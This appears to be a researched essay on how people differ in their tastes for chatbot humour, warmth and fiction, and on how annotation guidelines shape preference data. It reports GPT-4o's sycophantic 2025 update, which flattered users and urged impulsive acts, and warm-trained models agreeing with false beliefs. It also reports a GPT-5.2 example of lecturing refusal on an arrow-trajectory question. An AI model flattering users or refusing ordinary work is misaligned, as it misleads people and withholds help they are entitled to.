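Humour had the lowest average setting in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, at 2.14. The average was 1.77 for customer service, where one participant felt a joke could suggest the chatbot wasn't taking a request seriously. Participants wanted more humour in story writing (2.67) and gaming (2.57), though some had reservations about any joke from an AI. One said they generally wanted information or help from it, "not a laugh".

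These settings show how much joking people want, but two people who both choose 4 may still laugh at different jokes. Much of the research on such differences uses the *New Yorker* caption contest, in which readers submit captions for a cartoon and other people rate them as unfunny, somewhat funny or funny. A contest attracts several thousand captions, and each gets from a few dozen to a few thousand ratings, according to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a set of difficult tests for language models.

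Some cartoon captions have broad appeal. *Humor in Collective Discourse* (2015) compared ways of picking the funniest captions for 50 cartoons by having raters judge captions side by side. The raters tended to prefer captions that were negative, about people, or worded like many other entries.

Experts also agree with one another, at least when the captions differ greatly in popularity. For *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025), five experts, including well-known cartoonists and editors, judged two pairs of captions from each of 50 contests. The crowd had ranked the captions in one pair 1st and 1,000th, and those in the other 30th and 300th. The experts' agreement was strong, and Bob Mankoff, who created the contest, matched the crowd's ranking most often. In earlier tests, the language model GPT-4 Turbo picked the crowd's favourite from a pair about 70% of the time.

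As with the ratings of paintings, a stable ranking of captions can hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose the ratings for two captions are as follows:

| Caption | Funny | Somewhat funny | Unfunny | Average, from 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 40% | 1.9 |
| B | 20% | 30% | 50% | 1.7 |

With 2,000 ratings each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.03, so A's lead is almost certainly real. But if a person's ratings of the two captions are unrelated, 39% of people will rate A higher, 26% will rate B higher, and the rest will rate them the same, so two in five of those with a preference will disagree with the ranking.

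A test based on the ranking would count those people as wrong. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) acknowledges that humour is subjective and that research on the contest has modelled raters' average preferences. It also scores models separately against the crowd's choices and the magazine editors' choices, which at least allows for two audiences with different tastes.

Researchers could use Hönekopp's retest method to separate private taste in humour from inconsistency, preferably with captions close in rank. They would also need to try it with a chatbot's own jokes, since some people may enjoy a caption from another reader but not want the same joke from a machine.

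### ChatGPT's changes of tone

Preferences about warmth have had the most visible consequences. OpenAI has repeatedly changed the tone of ChatGPT's default model since April 2025, and users have complained both that it was too warm and that it was too cold.

The first episode began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, which it began withdrawing four days later. OpenAI described the model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

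OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Before the release, a small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

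In August 2025, many users found the newly released GPT-5 less engaging than GPT-4o, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it 'warmer and less annoying'* (2025). OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o and made GPT-5 warmer, saying that people had found the new model too formal. In a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, OpenAI said that it had added small touches such as "Good question" and had found no increase in sycophancy in internal tests.

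Some people disliked the warmer version. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user who was about to release a product built on GPT-5 complained that "Great question!" had started appearing in its responses.

OpenAI made its next model, GPT-5.1, more conversational in November. When it released GPT-5.2 a month later, it said the default version kept this warmer tone, according to a release note reproduced in Devicebase's *GPT-5.2 Instant is a fast yet powerful workhorse for everyday work* (2025). Some users complained about the tone anyway, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI soon added a setting for warmth, but kept adjusting the default. The table lists changes in the first half of 2026, taken from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026).

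| Date | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational and better at adapting its tone to the context |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and less "overly declarative" phrasing |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More concise, with fewer emoji but the same warmth |
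| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural in everyday conversation, with fewer long or bullet-heavy answers |

In June, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant more conversational again, as Mirchandani (2026) reported in *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to*. When GPT-6 came to ChatGPT in October, OpenAI's announcement in the *ChatGPT release notes* covered visuals, interactive elements and faster answers but did not mention warmth.

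The March update shows how small a change of tone can be. OpenAI admitted in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that GPT-5.2 Instant could sound "cringe" and make unwarranted assumptions about people's emotions. In its example, a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, and the old model began by telling them that they weren't broken. OpenAI praised the new model for leaving this out, but the new answer's first sentence also reassured the user that there usually isn't anything wrong with people in this position. The new answer differed mainly in talking about people in general before turning to the user.

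Other complaints about tone were partly about content. OpenAI had heard that GPT-5.2 Instant could be preachy, and gave the example of a user asking for help calculating an arrow's trajectory over a long distance. GPT-5.2 Instant began with a long explanation of what it couldn't help with, then offered only general physics or fictional scenarios. The newer model agreed to help and asked about the bow and the distance. A user who preferred the second answer may have cared more about getting the calculation than about being lectured.

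### Why complaints can't measure the split

OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". Users' reactions to the August revision support this, as some welcomed the extra warmth and others wanted it removed.

But the complaints don't show how many people were on each side. Someone who is happy with ChatGPT's tone has little reason to post about it, so a few hundred angry posts can make discontent seem widespread among hundreds of millions of users. Complaints can also be mistaken. TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'* reported that some users thought ChatGPT was as sycophantic as ever, while the reporter's five tests suggested otherwise.

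People may also have been objecting to something other than tone. Users said that GPT-5 gave shorter answers, was slower and allowed fewer prompts. Others may have missed a familiar voice and would have complained about any replacement.

Usage figures are only a little more informative. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could be about 100,000 people. However, OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back in response to paying subscribers, and the 0.1% appears to include free users. If only one user in 20 could choose GPT-4o, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. Some people who liked its warmth may have moved to newer models that OpenAI had made warmer, while others may have kept using GPT-4o for creative work.

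A representative sample wouldn't have been enough either. The users who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o before its release liked it. Arena's voters also slightly favoured a positive tone, and flattering answers in HUMAINE won slightly more often. OpenAI concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. To find out what people want over time, it could randomly assign users a warmer or cooler default for several weeks, switch them to the other, and ask which they would keep.

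### When warmth makes answers less accurate

Tone is only a matter of taste when it leaves the answer equally true and useful. If a user asks for the capital of France and says they think it is London, "Good guess, but it's Paris" and "No, it's Paris" differ only in tone, while the pleasant-sounding "Yes, you're right!" is wrong.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested whether training for warmth leads to more answers of this last kind. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations between people and chatbots, and rewrote each chatbot reply to be warmer while keeping its content. They then trained five models, ranging from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

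The researchers compared the warm models with the originals on questions with checkable answers. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, so a model that previously got 20 questions in 100 wrong would get about 27 wrong. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.

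They also added personal remarks to the questions. The table shows how much the warm models' error rate exceeded the originals' in each case.

| What the user added | Extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.8 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness made no significant difference, so the warm models weren't simply responding badly to any emotion.

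Several checks suggest that the warmth itself caused the higher error rate. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies, the error rate ranged from 3 points higher than the original to 13 points lower. The warm models gave shorter answers on average, but their error rate was still 7 points higher after adjusting for length. They refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. With one exception, they also did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could easily miss the problem.

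When the researchers instructed two models to be warm instead of training them to be, the error rate also rose, though usually by less and not as consistently. The largest increases, 14 points for one model and 12 for the other, came when the user stated a false belief.

The experiment's results depend on how the researchers produced the warm replies, so they don't prove that a warm chatbot has to be less accurate. Rewriting a correction to be gentler may also make it vaguer, and the models could have learned to soften facts along with their tone. The comparison with cold replies can't rule this out, because making a reply colder gives no reason to soften its corrections. A useful test would be to train models on warm replies that correct the user as plainly as the originals did.

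OpenAI's results suggest that a developer can improve accuracy without giving up warmth. The company reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on difficult subjects such as medicine and law, while keeping its warmth. But the two models differ in many ways, and a less warm version of GPT-5.5 Instant might have been more accurate still. OpenAI's statement that the warmer GPT-5 was no more sycophantic is more relevant, although its tests had missed GPT-4o's flattery a few months earlier.

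Making a chatbot warmer may reduce its accuracy most in the conversations where people most want warmth. Participants in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study set empathy at 2.14 on average for coding but 3.41 for wellbeing, and sad users were among those for whom Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made the most extra mistakes. However, 12 of the 327 participants in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study rejected empathy for every use of a chatbot, including one who didn't want a computer to imitate feelings it didn't have.

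## The merit of stories and poems

The merit of a story or poem can't be measured on a single scale, unlike formality or warmth, which a slider can set. This matters because people often ask chatbots for fiction. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of more than 500,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations, found that over a third involved fiction, such as original stories, role-play or fan fiction. Heavy users accounted for much of this.

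Studies of the quality of AI stories and poems seem to contradict each other. Porter and Machery found in 2024 that ordinary readers often preferred AI poems to poems by canonical poets, including Shakespeare. In the same year, a team led by Tuhin Chakrabarty had literary experts rank sets of four stories with the same plot, one from *The New Yorker* and three by AI models. The experts ranked the magazine's story first in 89% of the sets. In *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno tried to explain such conflicts. They suspected that readers valued different things, so the same text could deserve a high score from one reader and a low score from another.

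### A preference model for each reader

Marco and colleagues combined five public datasets containing 1,471 stories and the judgements of 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story. Some were simple, such as average sentence length and how much sentence length varied. Others required software to estimate the range of vocabulary, the spread of themes, the changes of mood, or how easily a language model could predict the next word.

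They started from the idea that each reader gives each feature a personal weight:

appeal of a story to a reader = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + … + w₁₇ × feature₁₇

To estimate what mattered to each reader, the researchers took every pair of stories that the reader had scored differently and calculated the gap between them on all 17 features. For example, if a reader gave a 6 to a story whose sentences averaged 22 words and a 3 to one whose sentences averaged 14, they would record that the reader preferred the story with sentences eight words longer, along with the gaps on the other 16 features. They then trained a separate random forest (a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees) for each reader to predict that reader's choices from these gaps. The forests did better than a simple weighted sum, which suggests that features matter in combination.

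Finally, they measured how much each feature contributed to the predictions for each reader, and had an algorithm sort the readers into two groups without any information about their expertise. One group consisted mostly of lay readers. Sentence length, grammatical complexity, vocabulary and readability best predicted their choices. The other group consisted mostly of critics and professional writers. The spread of themes, the variety of rhetorical devices, sentence rhythm and changes of mood best predicted theirs. Creative writing students fell into both groups.

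The table shows how often readers preferred the AI texts in four of the datasets.

| Texts | Human writers | AI writers | Judges | AI preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film synopses of about 80 words | Contributors to film websites | A small model trained on synopses | 68 business students | 57.6% |
| Comic stories of 250 to 1,200 words | Writing students | 12 language models | 10 creative writing students | 23.0% |
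| Synopses of imaginary films, about 600 words | The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 6 literary experts | 13.1% |
| Short stories of 1,000 to 2,400 words | *New Yorker* authors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | Critics and writers | 2.2% |

### Does expertise explain the difference?

The more expert the judges, the less often they preferred the AI text, but the writers and texts also differ from row to row. The business students compared synopses from film websites with synopses by a model trained to write them, while the literary experts compared GPT-4 with Pron, an acclaimed novelist. Nobody knows whether the students would also have preferred Pron to GPT-4. The researchers also told some students, sometimes falsely, who had written the texts, and this affected their ratings.

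Two of the datasets are evidence against a simple divide between experts and everyone else. In the fifth dataset, which is missing from the table, lay readers recruited online scored human stories higher than AI stories on every criterion, but the AI systems were old, the best being GPT-2. In the comic stories, all about a duel between the hero of *A Confederacy of Dunces* and a pterodactyl, GPT-4 earned higher average scores than the human writers on most criteria, though the humans did relatively well on humour and originality. The 23% for that dataset is low probably because it pools GPT-4 with much weaker models. In both datasets, the quality of the AI writer seems to have mattered at least as much as the reader's expertise.

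The results for both groups of readers are hard to interpret because each reader's model was trained on a single dataset and could only use features that varied there. Pron's synopses change mood far more than GPT-4's, with a variance of 0.91 against 0.36, so changes of mood would predict the choices of anyone who preferred Pron, including someone who liked him only for his ideas. An 80-word synopsis has about three sentences, which leaves little room for developing themes or varying the rhythm, so business students who cared about such things had almost no chance to show it.

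The importance of a feature also doesn't show whether a reader prefers more or less of it. If one reader always chose the story with longer sentences and another always chose the one with shorter sentences, sentence length would be equally important for both. The algorithm could group them together even though their tastes were opposite. To show that expertise makes a difference, researchers would need experts and lay readers to judge the same texts.

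### How researchers score creative merit

The simplest method is to ask which of two texts is better. Another is to use a rubric to assess qualities such as plot, language and feeling separately.

Chakrabarty's team based their rubric on the Torrance test, a psychological test of creative thinking. The rubric has 14 yes-or-no questions about a story's fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration, and three experts answered them for each story. The *New Yorker* stories passed on 84.7% of the questions, compared with 30.0% for Claude 1.3's stories and 27.9% for GPT-4's.

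The experts' total scores correlated at 0.69, which looks like strong agreement about literary merit. But they could have reached that figure just by agreeing that the magazine's stories were better than the AI ones. On average, a human story passed about 12 tests and a GPT-4 or Claude story about 4. Suppose the GPT-3.5 stories did about as well as the other AI stories. A quarter of the stories were human, so the gap of 8 alone gives the scores a variance of 0.25 × 0.75 × 8², or 12. Suppose also that the experts had no agreement at all about which human stories were better than other human stories, or which AI stories were better than other AI stories, and that their scores within each group had a standard deviation of 2.3. The correlation would be:

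12 / (12 + 2.3²) ≈ 0.69

Measured agreement is higher when the texts differ more in quality, as it is with photographs of faces. The figure is therefore weak evidence about whether experts agree on which of two good stories is better.

Other rubrics have produced lower agreement. Two creative writing students scored each pterodactyl story on ten qualities, including plot and humour, and their kappa was 0.48. For the dataset with lay readers recruited online, Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026), in *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, cite reliabilities from 0.28 for surprise to 0.56 for complexity, with an average of 0.40. These describe the average of three readers' scores. If R is the reliability for three readers, the figure for one is:

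R / (3 − 2R)

An average of 0.40 for three readers therefore becomes about 0.18 for one reader. The rest is private taste or error, and these datasets can't separate the two without a retest.

Liu and colleagues asked whether a text works as a story at all before asking whether it is a good one. Their three annotators looked for stages such as a disruption, an attempt to deal with it and a new state of balance. The reliability of their combined judgements was 0.64 for the number of stages and 0.67 for whether the events were connected, but only 0.36 for whether the story was logical. In one story, a man called Evan goes to buy a bicycle, forgets his money, then looks around the shop for something else he can afford. One annotator found this impossible, since Evan had no money. Another assumed that he had forgotten only the large sum for the bicycle and still had his usual cash. Both readings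 fit the text, so careful readers can disagree even about whether a story is logical.

In *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) recommend measuring individual attributes of stories instead of looking for one benchmark of narrative quality. This would help locate disagreements but wouldn't settle them, because two readers can agree that a story is surprising but badly paced and still differ over whether surprise or pacing matters more.

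#### When readers mean different things by one word

A rubric also relies on readers understanding its words in the same way. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) paired ten winning entries from a flash-fiction competition with GPT-4o stories on the same premises, and asked which story in each pair was kitschier. In their pilot study, 50.7% of the votes were for the AI story. This result could easily be taken for guesswork or an even split in taste.

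However, the researchers also asked participants to define "kitsch". The 101 people in the main study gave four different meanings, and their judgements depended heavily on which one they had in mind.

| What the reader meant by "kitsch" | Readers | AI story judged kitschier |
|---|---|---|
| Sentimental or emotionally manipulative | 35 | 85.1% |
| Easy to read and understand | 17 | 70.6% |
| Badly written or unenjoyable | 22 | 31.8% |
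| Quirky, with a niche appeal | 27 | 42.2% |

Someone who found the AI story sentimental and someone who found it well written could give opposite answers while agreeing about the story. "Creative" may be as ambiguous as "helpful", since one reader may take it to mean an unusual plot and another vivid description.

### Near-parity in one study, a rout in another

More recent comparisons between human and AI fiction also conflict. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 18 trained annotators compared 100 pairs of film plots, each with one human and one AI plot, and chose the more creative. At least two people judged each pair, and the human plot won in 88 pairs. The 95% confidence interval for the AI plots' share is 6.8% to 17.2%. Annotators were told to consider how predictable the plot was and how original its events were, so the result concerns invention more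 than prose or enjoyment.

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, found almost no difference between readers' creativity ratings for human and AI stories. They took 100 stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction from prompts, and had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models write 100 more. Their 115 readers, who didn't know which stories were AI-written, scored one story at a time for 11 qualities on a five-point scale. For overall creativity, the human stories averaged 3.16 and the AI stories 3.27. Judging by the standard errors, the true gap is between 0.14 in favour of the humans and 0.36 in favour of the AI.

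The AI stories scored significantly higher only on authenticity (3.50 against 3.27) and elaboration (3.54 against 3.17). With 11 comparisons, one such result can easily arise by chance. Neither difference would remain significant after a strict correction for this, though elaboration comes very close. The human stories averaged higher only on surprise, and that difference was small enough to be chance.

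Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Tutone and colleagues used newer models and compared them with amateurs on Reddit, while Lu and colleagues took their human plots from films. Choosing directly between two plots can also turn a small but consistent advantage into a lopsided result, whereas scoring each plot separately would show a small gap.

Translation may also have affected the result. In Tutone and colleagues' study, 91% of readers were native Italian speakers, and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian. Anyone who read those translations was comparing AI prose with AI prose, even though a person had invented the plot. The finding that readers saw little difference may therefore reflect the stories' content more than their style.

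### Experts and lay readers on the same excerpts

The strongest evidence on expertise comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), in which 28 experts and 516 college-educated lay readers judged the same pairs of texts without knowing who had written them. Nearly all the experts had, or were studying for, a Master of Fine Arts, the main US degree in creative writing.

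The experts also wrote the human texts, though nobody judged their own. Each text was an excerpt of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. The experts received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of what should happen. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors and repeated the comparison.

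The table shows how often readers chose the AI excerpt. The figures for the prompted models are calculated from the published odds ratios.

| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| Lay readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| Lay readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |

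The odds ratios make the preferences look more extreme. They divide the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, and since one excerpt wins whenever the other loses, the ratio is the square of the odds. An excerpt that wins 58% of the time has odds of about 1.4 to 1 but an odds ratio of 1.9. The paper reports "six- to eight-fold preferences" for human writing among experts, which means they chose it a little over 70% of the time.

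Majority voting also magnifies the difference. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), an account of the same experiment with 131 lay judges, uses the majority vote of three experts to decide each pair. The human excerpt won 82.7% of comparisons with the prompted models, but the AI excerpt won 62% after fine-tuning.

With the prompted models, lay and expert readers disagreed about the same texts, apparently because they valued different qualities. In their written reasons, lay readers mostly discussed flow and clarity, while experts discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI excerpts on average, though lay readers did so by a wider margin.

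The experts' initial dislike was partly a reaction to habits of AI prose. Software for detecting AI text flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more confidently it flagged a prompted excerpt, the less the experts liked it, while lay readers' preferences hardly changed. The density of clichés accounted for only about 16% of this link. The experts may have noticed other habits, or marked the text down because they suspected a machine had written it.

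#### How far the experts share a standard

After GPT-4o's extra training, the experts' kappa for quality was 0.67, so two experts would choose the same excerpt in about 84% of pairs. They chose the AI excerpt 58% of the time, so they can't have agreed just by spotting the human's excerpt and voting for it. The 0.67 is therefore better evidence of a shared standard than the 0.69 from the Torrance-based test. But the experts were all between 25 and 35 years old, and nearly all had trained in American creative writing programmes. Critics from another country or generation might agree with each other just as strongly but choose different excerpts. Agreement within a group also doesn't settle whether its standard should count for more than a lay reader's.

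Lay readers barely agreed on quality, with a kappa of 0.08 for the prompted models and 0.12 after fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute this to diverse tastes, but without a retest, careless reading is just as possible. A *New York Times* quiz that the paper cites doesn't resolve this either. More than 86,000 readers took part and 54% preferred the AI passages, an average that could combine two large groups with opposite tastes.

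The experiment has other limits as a test of literary merit. It compared imitations, and someone who imitates Atwood poorly may write well in their own voice. The fine-tuned models were trained on all of an author's books, while the human writers received 20 passages. The results before and after fine-tuning come from different sets of authors and models. However, among the 30 authors in both comparisons, the share of readers who thought the AI excerpt was better written rose after fine-tuning for 24, typically by about 13 percentage points. All the models date from 2024, so the experts' low opinion of the prompted excerpts may not apply to current chatbots.

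### LLM judges of fiction

Developers would save a lot of money if language models could judge stories as people do. Tutone and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B score their 200 stories on the same 11 qualities. It gave every AI story the maximum score of 5 for creativity, originality and four other qualities, so those scores can't be used to tell a good AI story from a poor one. It also rated the AI stories higher on average than the human ones for creativity (5 to 4.90) and novelty (4.90 to 4.20). Human readers had seen no significant difference between the two groups in either quality.

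Llama hadn't written any of the stories, so a bias toward polished or conventional prose would fit the results better than self-preference, as Tutone and colleagues call it. Among the human stories, Llama's ranking for elaboration correlated modestly with readers' (0.31, where 1 means identical order), but its ranking for surprise hardly correlated at all (0.01). Each story had only about two human ratings, so the readers' ranking was unreliable, and even an excellent judge would have matched it poorly.

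Other LLM judges have behaved differently. In Lu and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the human film plots an average of 2.69 out of 5 and the AI plots 2.02. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random human plot would outscore a random AI plot about three times in four. The paper nevertheless reports an accuracy of 51%, close to guessing, because it counted a plot as creative only if it scored at least 4 for both logic and originality. Only three of the 300 plots passed, all of them human. Claude could apparently tell which plots people would find more creative, but it scored the plots harshly.

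Narrower questions may suit LLM judges better. When Gemini 3 Flash assessed the structure and logic of Liu and colleagues' stories, its scores had an average correlation of 0.44 with the median of the three annotators, compared with 0.40 for one annotator against the median of the other two. This comparison slightly favours Gemini, because a median of three people is steadier than a median of two, but it suggests that Gemini was about as useful as another annotator. On logic, Gemini did no better than expected given that criterion's reliability of 0.36.

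Language models may also give style more weight than many readers would. Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Style over Story*, asked six models to pick 20 requirements for a story from a list of 200. The models picked requirements about style 1.78 times as often as requirements about events, even though the list contained 50 of each. Instructions to aim for quality or creativity did not meaningfully change this preference. This is only indirect evidence about LLM judges, because the models were planning stories rather than judging them.

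### Faults of craft and differences of taste

Some weaknesses should put off almost any reader, whether they like sad stories or cheerful ones. One of the models that Liu and colleagues trained wrote that a plane had crashed and killed everyone on board, then described the passengers shopping in Paris. Another version reported the crash twice. But a contradiction is a fault only if it defeats the story's purpose, and in a ghost story the shopping trip might be the best part.

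Clichés are harder to classify. They lowered the experts' opinion of an excerpt, but lay readers didn't think less of a text for having habits typical of AI writing. One explanation is that a phrase seems clichéd only to someone who has read it many times. If so, the disagreement comes partly from experience, and lay readers might come to dislike the same phrases after reading more fiction. A developer who removed clichés would please the experts and probably put off few lay readers.

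Equally experienced and attentive readers would still disagree for other reasons. Klinge and colleagues quote from two stories about a parent who drinks after causing a tragedy. In the competition winner's story, Tom sits on a park bench "with nothing and no one left to return to". In GPT-4o's version, Sam holds a whiskey bottle and a stuffed lion, and begins to hope that he can change. One reader may find Sam's resolve consoling and another may find it too easy, without either having missed anything in the text.

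The same applies to poems. Klinge and colleagues reprint an imitation of Lord Byron from Porter and Machery's experiment and find it competent but lifeless. The poem describes a sad and beautiful woman with eyes "like stars above". Another reader may enjoy its familiar images and plain emotion, since people tend to like things that are easy to take in. Ortlieb, one of the three researchers, has proposed with a colleague that people want familiar, comforting work when they feel vulnerable and more challenging work when they feel secure. If they are right, the same person might choose Sam's story one evening and Tom's the next, and a retest would record the change of mood as inconsistency.

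Readers who agree about the quality of a text can still disagree about whether it matters who wrote it. After the experiment with imitations, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the experts and told them they had sometimes preferred AI writing. Some experts began to doubt their own judgement. Others shifted their focus from the quality of the text to the writing process and the writer's intention. Blind comparisons are designed to exclude this kind of merit.

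Marco and colleagues call for experiments that change one feature of a story and keep the rest the same. A researcher could remove the second crash from the story about the plane, or give Tom's story a hopeful ending, and have experts and lay readers compare each version with the original on two occasions. A large majority for one version would suggest a fault in the other, while a split that persisted on the second occasion would suggest a difference of taste.

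## What annotation guidelines do to a split over taste

When raters keep splitting over style, a developer can rewrite the annotation guideline. In the necklace example from Zhang and colleagues, a rater with no rule to follow has to decide whether the 356-word answer or the 53-word one is better. If the guideline favours the shorter of two correct answers, the rater only has to see which is shorter. Two people with opposite tastes will then cast the same vote. Their tastes haven't changed, but they are now judging which answer fits the rule instead of which they prefer.

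### Descriptive and prescriptive guidelines

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call guidelines descriptive if they encourage raters to give their own views, and prescriptive if they require raters to apply one specified view. A researcher studying how opinions differ needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues think dataset creators should explicitly choose one approach. Otherwise the labels won't capture the range of opinion or consistently reflect a single view.

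A split vote under a prescriptive guideline is a problem to fix, because either an annotator misapplied the rule or the rule was inadequate. If the guideline is descriptive, the split may be what the researcher wanted to record, though it may also be an error.

To compare the two approaches, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters.

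| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel the post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group is the most instructive for questions of style. Its members had a rule, but it was so brief that they agreed with each other no more than people who were giving their opinions, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. An instruction such as "prefer concise answers" may likewise appear to give raters a standard while leaving them to rely on their own taste.

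The jump to 93.7% comes from one set of posts, which people judged one at a time with a yes or a no. A detailed guideline might help less with pairs of chatbot answers. Full criteria are also much harder to write for a good poem than for hate speech, which laws and company policies already try to define.

### How agreement can rise when nobody's taste changes

Suppose 60% of raters always prefer the longer of two correct answers and 40% always prefer the shorter. Two raters picked at random agree if both like long answers or both like short ones:

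0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

The developer then adds a rule in favour of the shorter answer. Raters follow it 90% of the time and choose the longer answer otherwise:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Under a rule favouring the shorter answer, agreement rises from 52% to 82%, although most raters still prefer longer answers. If the shorter answer is on the left half the time, kappa for the left and right choices rises from 0.04 to 0.64. A rule favouring the longer answer would have produced the same figures if raters had followed it as often, so the figures measure how consistently raters apply a rule but don't help in choosing one.

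The labels depend on which rule the developer chose. Before the rule, a majority of five random raters would have picked the longer answer in 68% of pairs. Under the rule, a majority would pick the shorter one in 99%. A reward model trained on the labels made under the rule would learn to favour short answers, even though most of the raters prefer long ones.

Even the remaining disagreement may come from taste. If everyone who likes short answers always follows the rule, all the exceptions come from the other 60%, who break it about one time in six. Those exceptions would look like occasional carelessness, but they would all favor the longer answer.

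### What published guidelines say about style

Few developers publish their guidelines, and those that do rarely include a rule as plain as "prefer the shorter answer". *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) observes that many protocols for collecting preferences "underspecify" the criteria, especially when the raters are experts.

LAION, the organisation behind the volunteer-made dataset OpenAssistant, told volunteers to think about which reply "best satisfies the request". Both sides in the necklace dispute could say they had followed this instruction. LAION also warned against judging quality by "personal beliefs", but that warning appears in the instructions for classifying users' messages, a different task from ranking replies.

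For the final evaluations of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues listed "not giving overly long or rambling answers" as part of being helpful. The closest they came to a rule about tone was a requirement, under harmlessness, to treat people with kindness and respect. One of their sample tasks was a story about a wise frog, but helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness cover little of what makes such a story good. In borderline cases, raters were told to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This is close to asking which answer they prefer, so a largely prescriptive guideline became descriptive in the cases where people were most likely to differ.

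People can find a guideline clear and still apply it differently. All nineteen contractors who answered a survey about the work agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, but the contractors who labelled the training data disagreed with each other on about 27% of comparisons.

### How NVIDIA revised its rule on length

NVIDIA has published enough of its guidelines to show how they changed. In *HelpSteer* (2023), its raters scored verbosity and complexity separately from helpfulness. When NVIDIA began asking raters to compare responses directly, it had to say how much these qualities should count. The table compares the guidelines published with HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang et al., 2024) and HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang et al., 2025).

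| Issue | 2024 guideline | 2025 guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Penalise "unnecessary verbosity" | Usually "no direct impact" on the ranking |
| Layout | Prefer "better formatting", which ranks above clarity | Prefer formatting that makes an answer more readable, as part of clarity |
| Complexity | Prefer answers that are easier to understand | Usually no direct impact, but personal preference may break a tie |
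| Answers that are otherwise equal | Prefer the shorter one | One passage allows a preference based on length, while another favours the shorter answer |
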